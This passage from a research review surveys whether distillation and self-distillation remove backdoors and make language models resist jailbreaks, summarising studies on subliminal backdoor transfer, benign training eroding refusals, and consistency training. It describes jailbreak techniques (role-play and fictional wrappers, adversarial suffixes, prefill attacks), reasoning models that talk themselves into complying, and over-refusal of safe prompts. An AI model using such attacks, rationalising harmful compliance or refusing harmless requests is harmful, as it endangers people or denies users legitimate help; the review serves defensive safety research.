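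Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this difference in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, though with hidden abilities instead of backdoors. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The distillation loss fell towards zero for both, so the two students' outputs were practically the same.

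The researchers then fine-tuned each student on Korean for up to 500 steps. The student that had started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the hidden ability, gave the same pattern. The student that started from the old weights faced a harder test than self-distillation would be, because its teacher was a different model and the training text included Korean, yet it kept much of the ability. A backdoor needs only its trigger to become active, without any fine-tuning.

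Lee and colleagues also tried students between the two extremes. They multiplied a model's weights by 1 − α and added random noise in proportion to α, then distilled the undamaged model into the damaged one. Larger values of α made the hidden ability harder to recover but took more training to repair. With Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, whereas the arithmetic model needed about 0.55. At its strongest setting, the method came close to matching retraining from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, a milder version lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%. A developer can evidently get some of the fresh student's advantage with less compute, but the amount needed is still high for a large chatbot.

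### When ordinary answers carry more than they show

The coverage argument assumes that a teacher's answers to ordinary prompts contain nothing about the backdoor. Research has found exceptions in subliminal learning, where a student picks up a trait from training text with no apparent connection to it, such as a fondness for owls from lists of numbers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) partly transferred a backdoor through number sequences that contained neither the trigger nor the response.

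Their student started from the same base model as the teacher, which theory suggests is important. According to the original explanation, summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), if teacher and student share their initial weights, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activations. That direction slightly alters even meaningless text, and a student trained to imitate the text learns an aligned direction. On this account, the trait does not pass between different models.

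Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's preference sometimes passes to an unrelated student, but weakly. In tests with small language models and preferences for particular animals, they counted the training runs in which a student's preference was stronger than in any control run. When teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, it happened in 19%, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Those students were already pretrained, so the figures are only indirect evidence about students that were not. Still, they suggest that a student unrelated to its teacher is safer than one that came from the same model, and that "no reason to acquire the backdoor" is a little too strong for either.

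### The case the sceptic concedes

In the one case where research_prime_space expected distillation to work, a model is fine-tuned to be deceptive and then distilled on its original data. This case fits the coverage argument if the deception rarely shows on the original data and the student does not start from the deceptive model's weights. A student that starts from those weights would keep the deception for the same reasons that it would keep a backdoor. Training it on the original text instead of the teacher's answers would give it a real training signal, but that is ordinary fine-tuning.

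Even where both conditions hold, the gain may be modest. Developers who still have the model from before the fine-tuning can go back to it. Distilling on the original data also loses any useful skills the fine-tuning added if, like the deception, they don't show in the model's responses to that data. The method makes most sense for someone who has only the altered model and the resources to train a replacement.

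Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to testing the concession in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They fine-tuned models to show one of seven traits, including misalignment, misanthropy and a mystical persona they called "bliss". In the main experiments, each new model started from the clean original and trained on its predecessor's advice about work, health and everyday decisions, so only the text could carry the trait forward. The traits mostly faded or held steady. More data tended to preserve them. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each round used 250 or 1,000 examples, and with enough data it could last for at least 20 rounds. In a related experiment where the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew markedly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs.

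Repeated copying from a clean start therefore doesn't reliably remove behaviour that the teacher shows openly, which counts against both the simplification argument and the concession. However, the traits in these experiments affected answers to everyday questions. A deceptive model that answered its original data honestly would give the student far less to copy, and the concession is most plausible for that kind of model.

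## Does training on a model's own benign answers reduce jailbreaks?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of scasper's first question. Such a test would start with a chatbot that is vulnerable to DAN-style prompts, retrain it on its own answers to benign prompts, and compare the success rate of the same jailbreaks before and after. It would also need to check how the chatbot responds to harmful requests without a jailbreak and how often it refuses harmless ones. The closest experiments all differ from this design, usually in the source of the answers, the training prompts or the kind of request tested.

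Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained 150 small language models and measured how often each one failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for safety training, but at 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different seeds. This suggests that the weak points come largely from pretraining. A student that starts from its teacher's weights inherits that pretraining, so it would probably fail on much the same prompts, though its overall failure rate could still be lower.

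Their results also count against testing with a single DAN prompt. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective after a new round of safety training in only 67% of model pairs. A retrained chatbot could therefore resist one template by luck while another worked better than before.

### Models retrained on their own answers

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose chatbots lost most of their refusals when the teacher saw a short cue, ran two further experiments that come closer to the proposal. In one, they fine-tuned each original model on a fixed set of 20 safe answers that it had written to harmful prompts. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell slightly, but this is little evidence of what training on answers to benign prompts would do. In the other, they distilled from a frozen copy of the original model, and compliance didn't rise, so the loss of refusals seems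 to require a teacher that changes along with the student.

The other experiment used only benign prompts. The researchers estimated how far a training step on each prompt would push the model towards harmful answers, picked the 20 prompts with the lowest estimates, and trained on them for 200 steps. Qwen3's compliance with harmful requests fell from 31% to 23% when the student wrote the training text, and to 28% when the teacher did. This result is the closest to a success for the proposal, but the same procedure raised Phi-4's compliance from 26% to 47% and 55% respectively. The teacher still saw the cue "Excellent", and the researchers needed a misaligned copy of the model to choose the prompts. The test requests also contained no jailbreak text.

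The Phi-4 result is also hard to reconcile with the early trials, where random benign prompts did no harm. If training on the prompts that look safest can double a model's compliance, a defender can't assume that an ordinary batch is safe. Repetition may be one reason for the Phi-4 result, since 200 steps on 20 prompts takes the model through each prompt about ten times.

How severe the damage appears depends on the benchmark. With the most damaging benign prompts, Qwen3 and Phi-4 reached 83% and 70% compliance on SORRY-Bench, which measures whether the model complied. On StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful the answer is, they scored only 24% and 21%. The benchmarks use different questions, but the gap suggests that many of the compliant answers contained little dangerous help.

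The Stanford student project on emergent misalignment also trained a model on its own answers, without any cue. In each of ten rounds, a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B answered 1,024 questions from the dataset of bad medical advice that had caused its misalignment, then trained on those answers. The share of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, reported as a 23% improvement. Each test had 400 answers, so the number of misaligned ones fell from about 70 to 54, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

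The students then trained a larger add-on for a mildly misaligned model, which lowered the rate from 10.2% to 5.8%. Multiplying the learned change by 20 at test time lowered it to 0.5%. When they started instead from a model with the misalignment amplified fivefold, the rate rose from 15.2% to 19.0%. All of these tests used eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and none used jailbreaks. The mildly misaligned model was also a favourable case, because fine-tuning had only recently damaged it and it was still more likely to give good answers than bad ones, which may not be true of a chatbot facing a DAN prompt.

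### Benign training can erode refusals

Benign training often makes a model lose refusals it already has, and self-distillation on benign prompts would have to avoid this before it could add any robustness. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied this loss in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It compared models trained to reason about maths or code with the chatbots they were built from. On 313 plain harmful requests, attack success rates were below 5% for the original chatbots and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

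The group included s1.1, several DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For s1.1, a thousand training examples were enough. The judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach set the threshold for success at 2, so the rates may include some fairly mild answers. That would not explain the contrast with the original chatbots, because the same threshold applied to them.

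In 20–60% of the successful cases, the model's reasoning included an excuse for complying. Given a request for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this "self-jailbreaking" because the excuses resemble those people put in jailbreak prompts. In more than 85% of these cases, the chain of thought had already identified the request as harmful. The models also kept their ability to identify harmful requests when asked, classifying them as unsafe with 95–99% accuracy.

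Yong and Bach found that maths training had strengthened a pattern of activity inside s1.1 that is associated with compliance. Each excuse strengthened it further and weakened a second pattern, associated with seeing the request as harmful. Strengthening the second pattern after an excuse restored refusals.

This training differs from self-distillation in that much of the text came from elsewhere and was meant to teach a new skill. But two of the model families, Nemotron and UniReason, learned purely by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Evidently, a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when it writes its own training text. Yong and Bach prevented most of the damage by adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data of s1.1. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful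 requests and kept its reasoning ability. Those 50 examples dealt with harmful requests, which a purely benign training set leaves out.

### Copying a safer model's refusals

If a model learns too little from its own answers, a developer might train it on answers from a safer model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, fine-tuned three student models on those responses, and tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training set. The experiment differs from the proposal in both its teacher and its prompts, but it should have had a better chance of working, because the training text dealt directly with harmful requests and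 o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts.

All three students nevertheless had higher attack success rates afterwards.

| Student | Before | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen3, but Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Larger models from the same three families also got worse.

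Zhang and colleagues propose that three causes compounded one another. The first is borderline data. When a short refusal would have been enough, o1-mini often wrote a careful discussion that stayed just within the rules, and a student may learn from this to engage with the topic without learning where to stop. A language model acting as judge classed 33.1% of the responses as borderline discussions of this kind and 57.2% as simple refusals. The second is that students can exaggerate a teacher's weaknesses, as some distilled models have exaggerated gender bias, so distillation may have amplified o1-mini's occasional failures. The third, to which they give most weight, is forgetting, in which narrow training overwrites what a model learned before. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points, which is consistent with forgetting.

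The last column of the table tests the explanation based on borderline data. With only simple refusals in the training set, Llama and Qwen3 became safer than at the start, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half. But maths accuracy stayed almost as low as before, so the kind of forgetting that damaged maths can't explain most of the change in safety, at least in Llama and Qwen3. Removing the borderline responses also made the training set smaller and more uniform, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate their effect. Training only on short refusals could also make models refuse harmless requests.

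### Losing less safety and gaining robustness

Training on self-generated answers has a better record of preserving safety while a developer teaches a model something else. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) developed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The model sees each task and reference answer from an ordinary training set and writes its own version of the answer, and the developer trains it on that version instead. For maths problems, the developer keeps the reference answer if the model's version reaches a different result.

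The rewritten answers are closer to what the model would have produced, so training changes the weights less, as expected from the zero-gradient argument.

Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-2-7B-chat. They measured jailbreaks by adding fixed adversarial strings to harmful requests. The original model's attack success rate was 11.2%, and fine-tuning on seven datasets changed it as follows.

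| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHermes (general) | 38.5% | 12.5% |
| Alpaca (general) | 47.3% | 13.8% |
| LIMA (general) | 41.9% | 21.9% |
| Dolly (general) | 73.5% | 27.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 45.2% | 34.4% |

SDFT beats ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. But it leaves the chatbot easier to jailbreak than the original model on five datasets, and about the same on MagiCoder. These results are good evidence that training on self-generated answers preserves safety, but only the OpenFunctions result suggests that it might improve it.

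That exception is interesting because the training tasks were harmless and the test used jailbreaks, as in scasper's proposal. A second model, Llama-3-8B, also resisted jailbreaks slightly better after SDFT on OpenFunctions, giving harmful answers 3.8% of the time, against 5.2% for the original. But its rate on plain harmful requests rose from 4.4% to 7.9%, so it had become less likely to refuse in general. The adversarial text had hardly any effect on the original Llama-3, and after training it seems to have made harmful answers less likely. Such strings can be sensitive to small changes in the weights. An attacker would look for a new string, much as Carlini and Wagner devised new attacks against defensive distillation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other jailbreaks.

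Their scoring adds more uncertainty because they identified refusals by looking for keywords, which can be very inaccurate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate a request into a less widely used language. The average success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% when a language model judged the content. Keyword matching counts a model as jailbroken if it refuses in words not on the list or writes nonsense. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's style more than SDFT does, so keyword matching may exaggerate SDFT's advantage.

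Later methods designed to add safety give the model more than its own ordinary answers. *SHARD* (2026) distinguishes SDFT, which it describes as a way to prevent forgetting, from newer forms of self-distillation in which extra context makes the teacher safer than the student. One example is *EOPSA* (2026), which adds a hint to the teacher's prompt. If the request is harmful, the hint is to refuse and, at most, offer safe alternatives. If the request is benign, the hint is to answer fully without safety warnings.

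*ThinkSafe* (2026) trains a model on its own answers to both harmful and benign prompts. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the developer adds an instruction to refuse when collecting the model's responses to harmful prompts, and a second model filters out unsafe responses. The model then learns to refuse without the instruction. The benign answers are meant to preserve its general ability to follow instructions, while it learns to refuse from the harmful prompts, the added instruction and the filter.

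## Teaching a model to answer a jailbreak as it answers the plain request

ThinkSafe obtains its refusals by adding an instruction to the prompt. That instruction is often unnecessary, because a chatbot that complies with a jailbreak usually refuses the same request when a user states it directly. Consistency training uses that refusal as the target. The teacher receives the plain request, the student receives the same request wrapped in a jailbreak, and training pushes the student to respond as the teacher does. The two can have the same weights and still give different outputs because their prompts differ.

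*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a training pair. The plain prompt asks for a tutorial on making and selling counterfeit products, and the model refuses. The wrapped prompt asks for the same steps as part of a novel about a character trying to save a family from poverty. This time the model writes in its chain of thought that fiction seems acceptable, then starts to comply.

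Suppose that only three tokens could open the reply, with these probabilities.

| Token | Teacher p (plain prompt) | Student q (wrapped prompt) | Slope q − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.80 | +0.75 |
| "Well" | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |

Because the jailbreak prompt differs from the plain request, the gradients are large from the start, and a training step makes "Sorry" more likely where the model would have complied.

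Good results would show that self-distillation can teach a model to resist jailbreaks when the training set includes jailbreaks, which is a weaker claim than the one scasper wanted to test.

### Matching answers and matching activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the idea on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models. They also studied sycophancy, in which a chatbot adopts a user's mistaken opinion. Sycophancy and jailbreaks have the same structure, in that the model answers correctly until something irrelevant appears in the prompt.

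Output matching is ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own text. The model answers each plain prompt, and the developer trains it, in one pass through the data, to give the same answer when that prompt is wrapped in a jailbreak. The plain prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing attacks. The wrappers added role-play, put adversarial text before or after the request, or hid the request in a long list of harmless ones. Irpan and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the plain prompt and answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily each model refused before training. Without the filter, a model that already complied with some plain requests would learn to comply with the wrapped versions too, and could become consistently unsafe.

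Activation matching works inside the network. In a transformer, the type of network behind these chatbots, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and this running record is the residual stream. Write h(P, t, l; θ) for the numbers at token t and layer l when a model with weights θ processes prompt P. The loss is the average, over layers and tokens, of the squared distance

‖h(P′, t, l; θ) − h(P, t, l; θ₀)‖²

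where P is the plain prompt, P′ is the wrapped one, θ stands for the weights in training, and θ₀ for a frozen copy of the initial weights. The average covers only the run of tokens with which both prompts end, because training was unstable when it covered every position. It also stops before the reply begins, so this loss never shows the model a refusal. When the jailbreak text comes at the end of the prompt, the two versions may share little more than a closing marker, and the method has less to work with.

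Output matching protected Gemini 2.5 Flash much better but caused more over-refusal. The table gives attack success on two sets of jailbreaks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and the share of requests the model answered in two sets of harmless requests designed to look harmful.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak (benign) answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
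| Original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Before training, attacks succeed 57.5% of the time and the model answers 93.8% of the harmless requests, averaged over each pair of tests. Output matching lowers these averages to 5.7% and 75.5%, and activation matching lowers them to 38.1% and 88.3%. Some of the test jailbreaks used wrappers that were absent from training, so the models had learned something that generalises beyond the wrappers they were trained on. The harmless requests are unusually difficult, so most users would be refused less often than in these tests. The two sets are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts.

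The size of the trade-off varied between models. On Gemma 3 27B, output matching cut ClearHarm attack success from 76.4% to 11.0%, left XSTest unchanged at 93.0%, and lowered the WildJailbreak figure from 97.1% to 89.4%. For each method, Irpan and colleagues reported the run with the best combined score for safety and helpfulness on separate validation data, and some other runs on Gemini had smaller effects on both. They deliberately left out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which developers normally include in safety training, and they expect adding some would reduce over-refusal.

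Most of the protection seems to come from pairing jailbreaks with refusals, whoever wrote the refusals. After fine-tuning on answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (the last row of the table), average attack success was about 12.6% and the model answered 85.1% of the harmless requests, a combination some developers would prefer. For Gemma 3 4B, ClearHarm attack success was 3.9% after training on an older model's answers and 33.7% after training on its own. The model's own answers have the practical advantage of automatically following the developer's current policy on what to refuse. They also gave slightly higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in all three models where Irpan and colleagues made the comparison.

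### Where in the network to match

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more quantities inside the model that a developer could match. One is attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. The other is the activity in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others.

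Averaged over five models, matching attention reduced jailbreaks the most, although its lead over matching the residual stream was within the margin of error. Irpan and colleagues instead found output matching well ahead. The disagreement is sharpest for Gemma 3 27B, which both studies tested on ClearHarm. Gautam and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 51% after output matching on jailbreaks, slightly above the original model's 49%. The earlier study measured 76.4% for the original model, so the tests can't have been the same, but such a wide gap between the two studies' results makes the gains on any single model look less dependable.

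The choice of target matters most for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the chatbot's reply, usually an agreement to help. When Gautam and colleagues trained directly on such attacks, output matching eliminated the extra compliance that prefilling causes, while none of the internal methods worked. This is probably because a chatbot processes text from left to right, so its activations on the request can't depend on words that come later. Adding an opening to the reply leaves those activations unchanged, so an internal loss on the shared text provides no training signal.

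The three internal methods produce similar changes inside the network, while output matching produces a different one. Irpan and colleagues had seen a hint of this on Gemma 3 4B, where output matching moved the activations for plain and wrapped prompts further apart. Combining the two approaches hasn't helped so far. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained with both losses, 6.6% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests, about the same as with output matching alone. Gautam and colleagues also had no success interleaving methods or running them one after another.

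They then tested whether training against one problem helps with others. After training on jailbreaks with output matching, Gemma 3 27B became much less sycophantic, and prefilling raised its compliance by 34 percentage points instead of 52. But another version, trained to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers, became far easier to jailbreak, with ClearHarm attack success rising from 49% to 87%. They attribute this to the model having learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. They connect this with work by Africa and Mani, who argue that consistency training can entrench misalignment. The method teaches the model to respond to altered prompts as it does to the clean one, whether that response is good or bad, which is also why it can be used against a known trigger for bad behaviour.

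### Scoring the student's own answers

Output matching trains the student on an answer that the teacher wrote in advance. Han and colleagues argue that this leads the model to memorise the form of the training examples, so it generalises poorly to new attacks and loses other abilities. In their on-policy version, the student answers the wrapped prompt itself. The frozen teacher then processes the plain prompt followed by the student's answer and assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. The score for token y is

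δ = ln q(y) − ln p(y)

where q and p are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at that point in the answer. In the example of the three opening tokens, "Sure" scores ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and "Sorry" scores ln(0.10/0.90), or −2.20. Training lowers the probability of tokens with high scores and raises the probability of tokens with low ones. The average score over the tokens the student might write is

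0.10 × (−2.20) + 0.80 × 2.77 + 0.10 × 0.69 ≈ 2.07

This is the reverse KL divergence, Σ q ln(q/p). Ordinary distillation weights each token by the teacher's probability, whereas reverse KL weights it by the student's, so training mostly adjusts tokens to which the student already assigns high probability. If the student assigns almost no probability to a refusal, training does very little to raise it directly, and the refusal becomes more likely mainly because the compliant tokens lose probability.

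Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each with a role-play or fictional wrapper, and tested them on 100 others. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, the original models failed between 32% and 38% of the time. Output matching reduced the failure rate to at most 4.1% and on-policy training to at most 1.1%, so the test could hardly distinguish the two methods.

They then ran a much harder test, using reinforcement learning to train a second language model to break each defended model separately. For each of 83 new requests, this attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts, and it could read the target's reply and revise its prompt after each attempt. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

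| Model | Original | Output matching | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's main text gives lower figures for output matching, about 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models, but on-policy training does better on either set of figures. The zero for output matching on gpt-oss-20b is unimpressive because that model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. Han and colleagues also report that it refused far too much.

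On-policy training preserved gpt-oss-20b's maths accuracy, at 88.4%, but the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title understates the losses in other models. Qwen3-8B fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on the same problems and from 57.1% to 37.9% on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-4B kept its maths and science scores but followed detailed instructions correctly only 68.4% of the time, down from 84.3%.

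The comparison isn't entirely fair to output matching, because its learning rate was ten times higher. Irpan and colleagues found that output matching on jailbreaks did much less damage. Gemma 3 27B's MMLU score rose from 81.4% to 82.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 90.3% to 85.4%. The result against the adaptive attacker is still impressive, but that attacker learned from examples of the same role-play and fictional wrappers that appeared in training, so other types of attack might do better.

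### Recovering after a compliant opening

An on-policy method also trains the student on answers that have already gone wrong. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* gives a theoretical reason for this. Refusal training can concentrate its effect on the first few tokens of a reply, so a model may learn to open with a refusal under attack but not to stop complying once it has started.

Let r(w) be the probability that the model goes on to refuse when its answer so far is w. The paper calls this the recovery probability when w is a compliant opening. It satisfies

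r(w) = Σ π(v | w) r(w + v)

where the sum runs over possible next tokens v, and π(v | w) is the probability that the model writes v after w. Recovery from w therefore depends only on the model's probabilities at w and at later points in the same answer.

Training on a fixed refusal that begins "Sorry, I can't" adjusts the model's probabilities after "Sorry", after "Sorry, I", and so on, but never evaluates the model after "Sure, here". Suppose two models behave identically except after "Sure, here", where the first always goes on to refuse and the second always complies. Both have the same training loss. If each writes "Sure, here" on one attacked prompt in a thousand, their overall refusal rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, which an ordinary test would probably miss. But an attacker who can supply that opening would succeed against the second model every time.

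Making a known harmful answer less likely doesn't close the gap. A rival defence, distributional adversarial training (DAT), does this in addition to training the model on a fixed refusal. At each point in the harmful answer, DAT lowers the probability of the next token. The loss from this penalty is the same whether the model switches to a refusal or to another harmful phrasing.

These results assume that the model's probabilities at different points can vary independently. A real network uses the same weights everywhere, so training it to refuse after one opening will usually affect its behaviour after others. The proofs show that the training loss does not determine whether the model recovers, so experiments are needed to find out how a trained network behaves.

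When an attack works, the student itself writes compliant openings, and under the on-policy loss the teacher then scores what comes next. Let K(w) be the KL divergence between everything the student might write after w and everything the teacher might write after it, with the student given the wrapped prompt and the teacher the plain one. It equals the sum of the reverse KL divergences at each later token, averaged over the student's continuations. The main theoretical result is

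|r(w) for the student − r(w) for the teacher| ≤ √(K(w)/2)

To prove the bound, we group all possible continuations into those that refuse and those that don't. Grouping outcomes never increases a KL divergence. For two yes-or-no events, the divergence is at least twice the square of the difference between their probabilities, and rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

If the teacher recovers 95% of the time and K is 0.02, the student must recover at least 85% of the time. If the teacher recovers only 5% of the time, there is no guarantee at the same K, so the method needs a teacher that would itself recover from a compliant opening. The bound also weakens quickly as the response gets longer, because K adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens makes K equal to 2, where the bound is 1 and rules nothing out.

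The training loss in the experiments only approximates K. It averages over tokens instead of summing over them, covers only answers that a judge model rates as harmful, and groups together all tokens outside the teacher's 100 most likely. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that K is small.

The evidence for recovery is mixed. The researchers gave trained models the first few tokens of compliant answers and let them continue. On Qwen2.5-14B, the DAT model gave no direct refusals once the supplied opening reached eight tokens, and most of its replies looped or stopped early. The self-distilled model still refused in a substantial share of cases. On Llama-3-8B, however, both models complied in 9% of cases after eight tokens, and the DAT model refused explicitly in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for the self-distilled model.

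There is better evidence that training on a fixed refusal produces a narrow habit. In a sample of 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, 99.66% of those from the DAT version of Qwen were word-for-word the same, while almost every reply from the self-distilled version was different. Gautam and colleagues eliminated the effect of prefilling even though they trained on fixed answers. This also fits the theory, because their training examples included compliant openings and the loss therefore measured how the model continued from them.

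### Robustness and refused harmless requests

In each iteration of the full method in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, the researchers first attack the current model about 228,000 times using five types of automated attack. One type searches for adversarial suffixes, and the others have another model rewrite the request, perturb the text at random, evolve readable jailbreaks, or generate prompts with a different kind of language model. The researchers keep a sample of the successful attacks and drop any request that the teacher answers when asked plainly. The student then trains on its own harmful answers to those attacks. The trained student serves as both teacher and student in the next iteration. On Qwen, the pool shrank from 5,784 attacks on 99 training requests to 11 attacks on nine.

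For Llama, the teacher had an extra instruction saying that the request was harmful and that the teacher must refuse, which makes this version closer to ThinkSafe. Llama's training pool also included plain harmful requests, because repeated sampling sometimes produced a harmful answer without any jailbreak.

The main measure of robustness counts a harmful request as broken if any attempt succeeds, across four types of attack and 1,000 repetitions of the plain request. The researchers used 100 requests that were not in the training data. They measured over-refusal with XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which contain words or themes that often appear in harmful ones.

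| Iteration | Qwen2.5-14B: any attack succeeds | Qwen2.5-14B: safe prompts answered | Llama-3-8B: any attack succeeds | Llama-3-8B: safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 84.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 70.0% | 93% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 22% | 25.6% | 34% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 14% | 31.2% | 23% | 56.8% |
| 7 | – | – | 8% | 44.0% |

Both models became far harder to attack but much less helpful on safe prompts. Qwen's final version answers 78 of the 250 safe prompts, down from 210. Its refusals suggest that it reacts to surface features. Refusal of prompts with an innocent second meaning rose from 8% to 68%, and refusal of figurative language from 4% to 64%. In one case, it called stopping a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands to do it. Nearly all of its refusals were indirect in this way, and some contained useful help, so the drop in compliance somewhat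 overstates what users would lose. Qwen's MMLU score fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%, so general knowledge tests are a poor check for over-refusal.

Llama's 8% attack success rate is probably a slight underestimate. Training continued for ten iterations, and the researchers reported the seventh because it had the lowest attack success of those they tested fully. The ninth and tenth scored 14% and 16% with about the same level of over-refusal. The researchers also trained each model only once and tested it with the same types of attack as in the training pool, although they aimed these at new requests and at the defended model.

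At least one attack succeeded against the rival DAT models on 44% of requests for Qwen and 47% for Llama. These models answered 50.0% and 42.4% of the safe prompts, respectively. On Llama, self-distillation was much more robust than DAT with a similar rate of over-refusal, but on Qwen the extra robustness came with more refusals of safe prompts. The size of DAT's disadvantage depends heavily on the attack in which another model rewrites the request. That attack broke the DAT version of Qwen on 35% of requests in this study, compared with 0% in the original DAT results. The original results for all attacks together were 18%, which is close to the self-distilled model's 14%.

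Applying two iterations of self-distillation to the DAT version of Qwen reduced the success of any attack from 44% to 1%. The share of safe prompts answered also fell, from 50.0% to 35.2%, but the combination was more robust and slightly more helpful than self-distillation alone.

### What the benign anchor does

All of these results include a second part of the loss, the benign anchor. In each update, the student answers eight harmless prompts, and the teacher scores those answers after seeing exactly the same prompts. For Qwen, they came from UltraChat, a large set of ordinary conversations. The total loss is

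L = L_attack + λ L_benign

with λ set to 1. The benign term is self-distillation on benign prompts, and it has an effect only once training on attacks has begun to change the student's harmless answers.

To measure the anchor's effect, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B for one iteration with and without it. They did the same with a method that trains on the teacher's fixed answers.

| Llama-3-8B after one iteration | Any attack succeeds | Safe prompts answered |
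|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 80.0% |
| Self-distillation with anchor | 98% | 75.6% |
| Self-distillation without anchor | 1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed answers with anchor | 51% | 40.4% |
| Fixed answers without anchor | 4% | 1.2% |

Without the anchor, the self-distilled model refused all 250 safe prompts, so its 1% attack success rate is of little use. With the anchor, the model stayed helpful, but attacks still succeeded on almost every harmful request after this first iteration. The study doesn't show that the anchor adds any robustness. The anchor probably helps by slowing the model's drift towards refusing everything, which gives further iterations time to make the model safer while it can still answer harmless requests.

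The table doesn't show whether self-distillation is better than training on fixed answers, because the two reached different levels of robustness after one iteration. Two more iterations of training on fixed answers, with the anchor, cut the rate at which any attack succeeded to 2%, but the model then answered only 3.6% of the safe prompts. The main Llama run did far better overall, answering 44.0% of the safe prompts with an attack success rate of 8%, but it had a lower learning rate, more iterations and an instructed teacher.

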